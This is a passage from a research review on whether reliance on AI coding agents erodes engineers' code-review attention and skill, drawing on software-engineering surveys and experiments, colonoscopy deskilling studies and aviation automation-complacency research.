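A later analysis makes habituation look a little less likely. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the wording of 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. The reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the earliest group of reviews to 17.5 in the latest. Their comments also referred to specific code and asked for specific actions about as often as before. Skimming might be expected to produce shorter and vaguer comments,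 so this suggests that reviewers still read carefully when they found something to say. They could still have been skimming the changes they didn't comment on, which left no text to analyse.

Both explanations are probably true of some reviewers, but we can't tell from these records how many fit each one. Researchers could get better evidence by tracking what share of approved changes later needed repair. If the added trust was justified, that share should not have risen as approvals did. Researchers could also plant known faults among ordinary pull requests and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them as they gain experience with an agent, much as aviation researchers have tested pilots by making reliable automation fail.

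A reviewer's trust in an agent can also be justified on average and still lead to a bad approval. Suppose that after fifty harmless database changes from the agent, the online shop's reviewer trusts it enough to skim the next one, which blocks orders. She judged the agent's record correctly, but a good record on routine changes was little evidence of how it would handle a table with several hundred million rows.

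### Does knowing that AI wrote the code change how people read it?

Experimenters can control for changes in code quality by showing people the same code under different labels. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, and varied which passages they labelled across participants.

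Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since long jumps suggest skipping. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, so participants seem to have read labelled code just as thoroughly, but more slowly.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring attention directly, and it shows no sign of complacency. But the conditions favored careful reading. Participants knew their gaze was being recorded, and they had up to ten minutes for about 77 lines of code, with no other reviews waiting. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many participants found them. The one-hour session was also too short for anyone to get used to an AI tool's work.

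*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they start with less trust in an AI-authored pull request than in a human-authored one, but they described much the same range of checks for both.

That initial wariness may wear off. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in October and November 2025 with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said that the author had used AI, and whether it described the author as a "Level 1" engineer, the most junior grade, or a "Principal" engineer, a very senior one.

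The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. The author's rank affected the ratings but not the number of comments. Engineers rated identical code as higher quality, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it. The differences were small, about 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence, and senior reviewers showed the bias as much as junior ones.

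Butler and colleagues suggest that the AI label had no effect because reviewers were familiar with AI. They cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI thought less of engineers who used it. The GitHub records also fit this explanation, since reviewers at first approved agents' changes less often than people's and later approved them more often.

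Butler and colleagues didn't ask engineers about the label, so some may not have noticed it. At least some did, since 28 of 238 written responses to labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for unlabelled code. More importantly, the message described AI as helping a named person, and engineers might treat a change made by an agent alone quite differently. The experiment also measured engineers' opinions of the code, not how well they found its faults. Reviewers can evidently be disengaged even when the author isn't an AI. Some participants left no comments at all, even on code with planted bugs, so partway through, the researchers began to require at least one.

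An author's rank may matter more than the AI label in reviews of AI-written code. Reviewers have long used what they know about an author to decide how closely to look. In Newman and colleagues' study, one developer said they used to review less rigorously when the author had a record of writing code that works, but now give every pull request the scrutiny they would give an intern's. That seems wise, because a principal engineer's name on a change no longer means that a principal engineer thought it through. But if reviewers still respond to the name, as they did in Butler's experiment, they could miss an agent's mistakes because they trust the engineer who submitted the change.

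### What reviewers say about their own reading

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers whether they were still as thorough as they wanted to be. They interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and based their 2026 survey on the interviews. They emailed the survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code and used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished. Each person saw only some of the questions, so a few hundred people answered each question below. These questions all compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding. Respondents not counted below gave neutral answers.

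| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| The change under review is too large | 60% | 13% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
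| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code that often. These problems make each other worse, because a hurried reviewer can still spot a missing test or a badly named function, but must read slowly to catch code that looks right and passes its tests while doing the wrong thing.

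Fatigue could reduce attention even in people who don't trust AI at all. One developer, whose job required staying in full control of the code, told the interviewers, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." A warning about complacency would do little for someone who already knows the code needs reading but is too tired to read it closely.

The survey gives less reason to worry that code is merging unreviewed. Newman and colleagues found no significant change in how often a pull request merged without a review that the respondent had wanted to give it. Their result may differ from He and colleagues' because the company in that study had an output target, or because the survey question leaves out changes that nobody wanted to review.

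Some of the lost thoroughness may be deliberate. Most of these developers said their reviewing had shifted toward design and intent, and reviewers who are considering whether a change should exist may spend less time on each line of it. Some interviewees said the shift happened because AI tools had already dealt with minor faults, which left them free to think about larger ones. Others said they had too many changes to read and had to choose what to look at.

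The shift has also made the job harder in one respect, since more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less in advance. Interviewees explained that AI makes it quick to build and try out a design, so teams often consider the design and the code together in one pull request. The reviewer then first sees the design after it has been built, and may be reluctant to send it back.

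These answers depend on people's memories of how they worked before, and reviewers who feel overwhelmed may have been more willing to fill in the survey. The averages could also understate the strain on senior engineers. The interviewees, who were mostly senior and reviewed a great deal, complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored feedback more than they used to. But in the survey, which went to a random sample of reviewers, more people said these problems had become less common than more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers may encounter such problems more often.

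### The shortcuts that experienced developers use

People with too much to read find substitutes for reading. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervised coding agents. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day. They put a lot of work in before the agent began, writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. When it had finished, they relied on four shortcuts to check the result:

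- **Reading the plan instead of the code.** Developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, so if they liked the plan, they accepted the work.
- **Treating passing tests as proof.** One developer argued that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over summaries, lists of functions or diagrams that the agent had drawn, looking for anything out of place.
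- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** Developers who didn't know a programming language or a library tended to accept what the agent had done with it. One gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Unlike the others, the last shortcut can undermine a review even when the reviewer reads everything. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but they did not know enough about Go to judge them.

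Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these habits aren't laziness, because no one can follow everything an agent does and people have to settle for checks that are good enough. The developers also adjusted their checks to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on demo prototypes. Another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of it. This is a reasonable way to allocate limited attention, as long as people can tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

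Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, most gave their agents fairly small tasks, and nobody counted how often a shortcut let a fault through. They were also mostly checking work they had asked for themselves, so they were acting as authors rather than reviewers. That matters for code review because a reviewer may assume the author has already read the change carefully. At the online shop, the agent's plan would have included adding an index, the tests would have passed, and an author who looked quickly would have seen an index command where they expected one. If the author had stopped there, the command would have gone, still missing a word, to a reviewer with twice as many changes to read as the year before.

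## Has a loss of skill been measured in experienced people?

None of the studies described so far tested whether experienced engineers have become worse at recognising faults when they read closely. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) surveys research on what people can do alone after using AI, and it cites no study of senior engineers either. Such a study may exist, but for now, claims that AI has or hasn't eroded senior engineers' skill rely on evidence about other groups. The nearest evidence comes from mostly junior engineers learning a new tool, and from experienced doctors searching the bowel for growths.

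### What a direct test would need

A direct test would have experienced engineers review code with known faults, then review different code of equal difficulty after a year or more of heavy AI use. A comparison group that kept writing most of its code by hand would take both tests. Without that group, researchers could not tell a loss of skill from the effects of a harder second test or anything else that changed between the tests. Ideally, they would assign people to the groups at random, because engineers who choose to avoid AI may differ from those who use it heavily.

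Tests for a loss of skill should have all participants work without AI, because bad advice can lower an expert's score even when no skill has been lost. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. A loss of skill is very unlikely to explain this difference, because the readers' accuracy changed from one image to the next depending on the suggestion.

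The engineers would also need plenty of time, and perhaps a warning that the code contained at least one serious fault, so that a low score would not just mean they had skimmed the code. They should review both unfamiliar code and code from their own systems, since general reviewing ability and knowledge of a particular system can fade separately. A design task would also be useful, although it is harder to score.

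It may be too late to run the ideal study. Almost 98% of the engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft already used AI to write code, so a comparison group would be hard to find, and few engineers have a score from before they started using AI. A company could still ask a randomly chosen group of engineers to write part of their code by hand for a year. That would show whether more practice helps, but not how much skill they had already lost.

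Surveys can't fill this gap, because they record what people think is happening to their skills without measuring it. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that 73% of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh agreed that AI may harm collaboration, learning or skill growth. The question combined all three, and only 12 of the respondents had more than ten years' experience. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, some of whom described learning new skills with AI.

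### Learning something new with AI

The closest experiment in programming is a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Anthropic, which published an account of the trial, says that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. They had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but did not know Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. (An asynchronous program can start a slow job, such as fetching a web page, and do other work while it waits.)

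Participants had up to 35 minutes to build two features with the Trio library. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct answer on request, while the other worked without AI. Both groups then took a quiz without AI, mainly on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Anthropic gives the gap as 17%, which should be 17 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

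Scores varied much more with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
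| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people who had no AI. Nearly all of the difference between the two main groups came from another 12, who let AI do most of the thinking. Asking better questions might not have raised their scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood more about asynchronous programming may have found it easier to ask about concepts. The groups were also very small, with two to seven people in each.

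The study's main limitation for the question of skill decay is that nobody knew Trio at the start, so participants could fail to learn it but couldn't lose skill in it. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether using AI for an hour, or a year, made anyone worse at the Python they already knew. The quiz also came right after the task, so it can't show what people would remember a month later.

The result still matters for senior engineers, because they have to keep learning as databases and other tools change. Anthropic suggests that people without AI did better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Experience could help, since someone who has used several similar libraries has less to learn about the next one. The trial had too few senior engineers to show whether experience helps.

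Other programming experiments have the same limitation. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Sankaranarayanan. People with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was more structured, but when both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, against 39% of the structured group. The unrestricted group most likely failed more often because they never understood the code well, not because they forgot how to program.

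Burelli and colleagues recorded students' brain activity and eye movements while the students programmed. Some of the signals suggested that both undergraduates and graduate students were less mentally engaged when they had AI. But lower engagement during a task doesn't show a loss of skill afterwards, and graduate students typically have much less experience than senior engineers.

### Losing a skill or missing a tool

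An engineer whose coding agent goes offline for a day may feel that she has forgotten how to do her job. Perhaps she has, but she may simply miss a tool that used to do half of it. Trattner, writing about people who use AI to check factual claims, proposes measuring these possibilities separately. In simplified form:

- Later effect of past AI use = later unaided score of people who practised with AI − later unaided score of a comparison group
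- Tool-removal cost = current score with AI − current score without AI

Suppose two groups of senior reviewers each find 60 of 100 planted faults before either group has used AI. One group then works with AI for a year while the other works without it. The table shows three possible results after that year.

| Result after a year | AI users with AI | AI users unaided | Comparison group unaided | Tool-removal cost | Later effect |
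|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users kept their skill | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| AI users lost skill | 80 | 50 | 60 | 30 | −10 |
| AI users missed out on learning | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 | −10 |

If reviewers found 60 faults before they had ever used AI, 80 with it, and 60 after it was turned off, they have lost no skill, though a manager who saw only the drop from 80 to 60 might conclude that they had lost a quarter of it. The 20-point drop measures how much the tool helps, so it would be larger with a better tool.

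Comparing the groups isn't enough by itself either, because the later effect is −10 whether AI users got worse or stayed the same while their colleagues improved. You need the score from before the year began to distinguish decline from missed learning. Trattner therefore warns that doing worse than people who practised unaided does not by itself show deterioration.

AI use doesn't always leave people worse off afterwards. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI improved their performance while they had it, but afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. Trattner also cites a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI raised students' scores during practice but lowered them afterwards, while a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm.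 So the later effect seems to depend on the task and the kind of help. Failing to detect harm is weak evidence of safety unless the study was precise enough to rule out a loss that would matter.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best evidence about experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the live video. Four clinics in Poland introduced one in late 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after.

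The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

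This study is much closer than Shen and Tamkin's trial to the kind of test that has yet to be done on senior engineers. The doctors were experts doing real work, and the study measured their unaided performance before and after AI was introduced. But it had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI, and other things changed besides the introduction of AI.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search took. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting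 for age and sex can't remove unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the later period, compared with 28.4% before they had AI at all. Budzyń and colleagues think AI may look so useful in randomised trials partly because using it makes doctors worse without it, which would make the unaided examinations in those trials a poor baseline. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection in the later period, both with and without AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

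In Trattner's terms, the 2.9-point gap between aided and unaided examinations in the later period is roughly the tool-removal cost. The 6-point fall from the period before AI includes any later effect of using AI, along with the effects of everything else that changed that winter.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by one closer to average.

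### Less skilled or less watchful?

Even if AI caused the whole fall, skill decay is a doubtful explanation because it would have had to happen so fast. Nearly half of the examinations in the later period were still done without AI. The doctors performed 648 of these, only 18% fewer than in the earlier period, so they were still getting regular unaided practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They make this argument to rule out other trends over time, but it applies equally to rapid decay from lack of practice.

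The researchers favour the explanation that people come to rely on AI's recommendations and are then less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it. For a code reviewer, that would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to AI marking growths on the screen may search less actively even when the system is off. The researchers cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the doctor lost attention or skill, but attention might return much faster.

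In a published response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. A doctor with AI might spend less effort watching for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. This resembles the argument that engineers who write less code can think more about design. The interpretation is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

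Van de Sande and colleagues think reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In a reply, members of the Polish team described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. Sánchez likewise classes the result as a "signal", the review's label for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding.

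### A trial that found no decline

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

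The six experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three had a lower rate afterwards than before AI, and three had a higher rate. None of the group's changes was statistically significant.

The seven less experienced doctors started at 31.9%, rose to 39.5% with AI, and then fell to 36.3% without it. They finished no worse than they started, and only barely better once the analysis allowed for which doctor had performed each examination. Without the starting figure, the fall from 39.5% to 36.3% could be mistaken for a loss of skill caused by AI.

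The study by Pedersen and colleagues is the best evidence against the Polish result, but the two may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues measured how doctors performed without AI after it had been withdrawn. For the experienced doctors, this last phase came on average about four months after their AI phase. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with AI and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary and disappear once people stop using AI. That would be reassuring about lasting skill, but it would help less in software, where few teams plan to stop using AI.

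The Norwegian trial was also a weak test of heavy reliance, because AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection. Pedersen and colleagues think some doctors may have been reluctant to use it, and people who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The trial did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed subtler losses. It also had no group that never used AI, so improvement with experience could have hidden some decline.

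The trial's estimate for experienced doctors was also imprecise. It is statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial is therefore evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

A separate three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their hospital introduced AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years.

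### From colonoscopy to code

These doctors gave up much less of their work than many engineers have. The AI highlighted possible growths while the doctor still steered the camera, inspected the bowel and decided what to remove. A coding agent may write the whole change. The Polish doctors also worked without AI about half the time, whereas an engineer might go months without writing anything substantial by hand. If skills fade through lack of practice, engineers have more reason to worry than these doctors did. We can't infer the effect of several years with agents from a few months of limited AI use in a clinic.

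The skills differ too. Spotting a growth on a moving image mostly takes close watching, and a doctor who looks away for a second may not get another chance. A code reviewer can stop, reread and run the program, but recognising a dangerous index build takes knowledge that the changed lines don't supply. So even if the Polish doctors became less watchful, we could infer little about whether engineers lose the knowledge and reasoning that review needs. Research on pilots is more useful here because it has tested their ability to reason about a flight as well as to control the aircraft by hand.

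## What did aviation learn about pilots who rely on automation?

Automation does most of the routine flying on a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer works out the route and follows it, and an alerting system monitors the engines and instruments for faults. The pilots set up and supervise these systems. In simulator studies, researchers have found that people check automation less closely when it usually works, and that they get worse at some of the tasks it has taken over.

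The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) draws separate conclusions about crews who accept what the aircraft is doing without proper monitoring and crews who lose manual flying skills. Extra hand flying may do little to correct poor monitoring, and a pilot who watches the instruments closely may still have forgotten how to respond to a strange reading.

### Complacency about steady automation

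*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were overlooking far more of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changeable one.

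*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be part of the same research. In it, 24 adults worked through ten-minute blocks that each contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting. People whose routine switched between settings were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose routine stayed at one setting caught far fewer, with no detectable difference between the high and low settings.

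That last result is surprising, because people who matched their checking to the automation's record would have watched a routine that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions much more closely. The researchers had predicted that people would form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning it. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

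A lack of skill doesn't explain the misses, because both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the whole job by hand. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the routine off. People used to a steady routine then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the others.

Complacency also depended on having other things to do. When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they did it very well, regardless of how the automation behaved. Someone with three tasks pays less attention to the one a machine is already doing, which is sensible until the machine fails. Even the high-reliability setting was far less reliable than an airliner's systems. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that automation with 99% reliability or more would also cause complacency, but they didn't test it.

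### Following the machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead to what Skitka, in *Automation*, calls omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system didn't alert them to it. In a commission error, they follow a false instruction from the system without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In Skitka's first study, for NASA, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that needed a response, such as resetting a gauge. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a false instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The table below shows the average number of correct responses (the 6.0 was calculated by subtracting the other figures in its column from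 the total).

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six, so they did better with it overall. At these rates, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong about roughly a fifth of events. This estimate assumes that students would have kept responding to it the same way and that all errors matter equally. In a real aircraft, missing one engine fire could matter more than making hundreds of radio calls on time.

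On average, the students underestimated the aid, believing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues set similar traps for pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Some shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. Mosier looks back on this study and a later one in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), and describes a "phantom memory" among the pilots, who justified the shutdown by recalling several other signs of fire that had not been there.

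### Does expertise protect people?

Mosier thinks experience can make this kind of mistake more likely. Experienced pilots recognise familiar situations at a glance, which works well when they judge through the window whether a runway looks right. It works less well with computer displays, because the same figures can mean different things in different modes. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, its pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The setting "–33" instead made the aircraft descend at 3,300 feet a minute, and it flew into a mountain. The setup looked almost the same in both modes, so a pilot who expected the right one could easily think they saw it.

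*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

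This is good evidence that expertise doesn't make anyone immune to these errors, but it doesn't show that experts and novices are equally prone to them. An expert who does look at the right instrument may understand it better than a novice would.

The conclusion about training is also slightly too strong. In a second study, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Neither kind of error became less common when students had a second crew member, were told they must verify what the aid told them, or saw the word "Verify" beside each of its messages. But when the researchers explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, students followed 2.6 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The explanation did not change how many unannounced events they missed, perhaps because it is easier to question a message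 on the screen than to notice that one is missing.

Pilots also differed in ways that experience did not explain. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They may simply have been more careful people, so this doesn't prove that a sense of responsibility can be taught.

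In another study that Mosier describes, pilots who saw conflicting information took longer and checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed the problem correctly less often.

### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the best test of whether pilots keep their skills. The researchers put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. A copilot working with the researchers carried out each pilot's instructions but offered no advice.

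In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their skill at scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but had lost more of their ability to remember procedures, work out the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations. Airline pilots, however, fly all the time, and can keep these thinking skills in use by following what the computers do. Casner and colleagues started from the 1971 experiment and wanted to know whether airline pilots had kept their thinking skills this way.

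The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, though Casner and colleagues describe them as a little rusty. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off. Without either system, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% when the automation was flying, but that difference could be due to chance.

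Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, which they had all learned to do in training but none still practised. All but one could tune the equipment and all but one could fly to the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, all by at least two nautical miles, and six pilots then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

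Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that keeping an up-to-date picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work."

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns the crew, then made instruments fail. They recorded how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
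|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. In the first two cases, another cockpit instrument gave the correct reading, but about a third of the pilots did not visibly check it. When the airspeed readings failed, most pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

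This looks more like a weakness in skill than a lapse of attention, because the pilots had seen the problem and still struggled to resolve it. But Casner and colleagues had no comparison group who flew with less automation, and no earlier scores to show how well these pilots could once do the tasks. The pilots did say they had received plenty of training in them when they learned to fly. The sample was also small, with only 16 pilots, all volunteers.

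Casner and colleagues suggest that complacency may itself cause skill decay. About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). One explanation is that pilots who follow the computer's work keep practicing their thinking skills, while those who let their minds wander gradually lose them.

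The correlations can't establish that link between the two problems, because Casner and colleagues measured wandering thoughts and errors on the same day. A tired or easily distracted pilot could score badly on both without having lost any skill over the years.

Occasional practice may not be enough. Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures and doesn't teach a general way of dealing with strange ones.

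### Recent practice counts more than years of flying

A pilot's total experience is a poor guide to how well they fly by hand today. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared two groups at one European airline. Long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month. Short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the study as part of their work, which avoided the usual problem of confident pilots being more likely to volunteer.

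Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in which the autopilot failed, and had to land by hand. Seven of the 27 captains drifted outside the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains were 20 years older on average, and their aircraft was more than four times as heavy as the first officers'. The captains' latest simulator sessions had concentrated on executive decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

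*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul routes. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted manual flying performance better than anything else. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total flying hours or time since flight school. Ebbatson had already found a similar pattern in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), especially in how well pilots controlled their speed. Ebbatson and colleagues published related results in 2010.

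These studies are better evidence about practice than about automation. Long-haul pilots land less often partly because each flight takes so long, and would do so even without an autopilot, so automation is not the only cause of too little practice. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, found that pilots used to more automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than those used to less.

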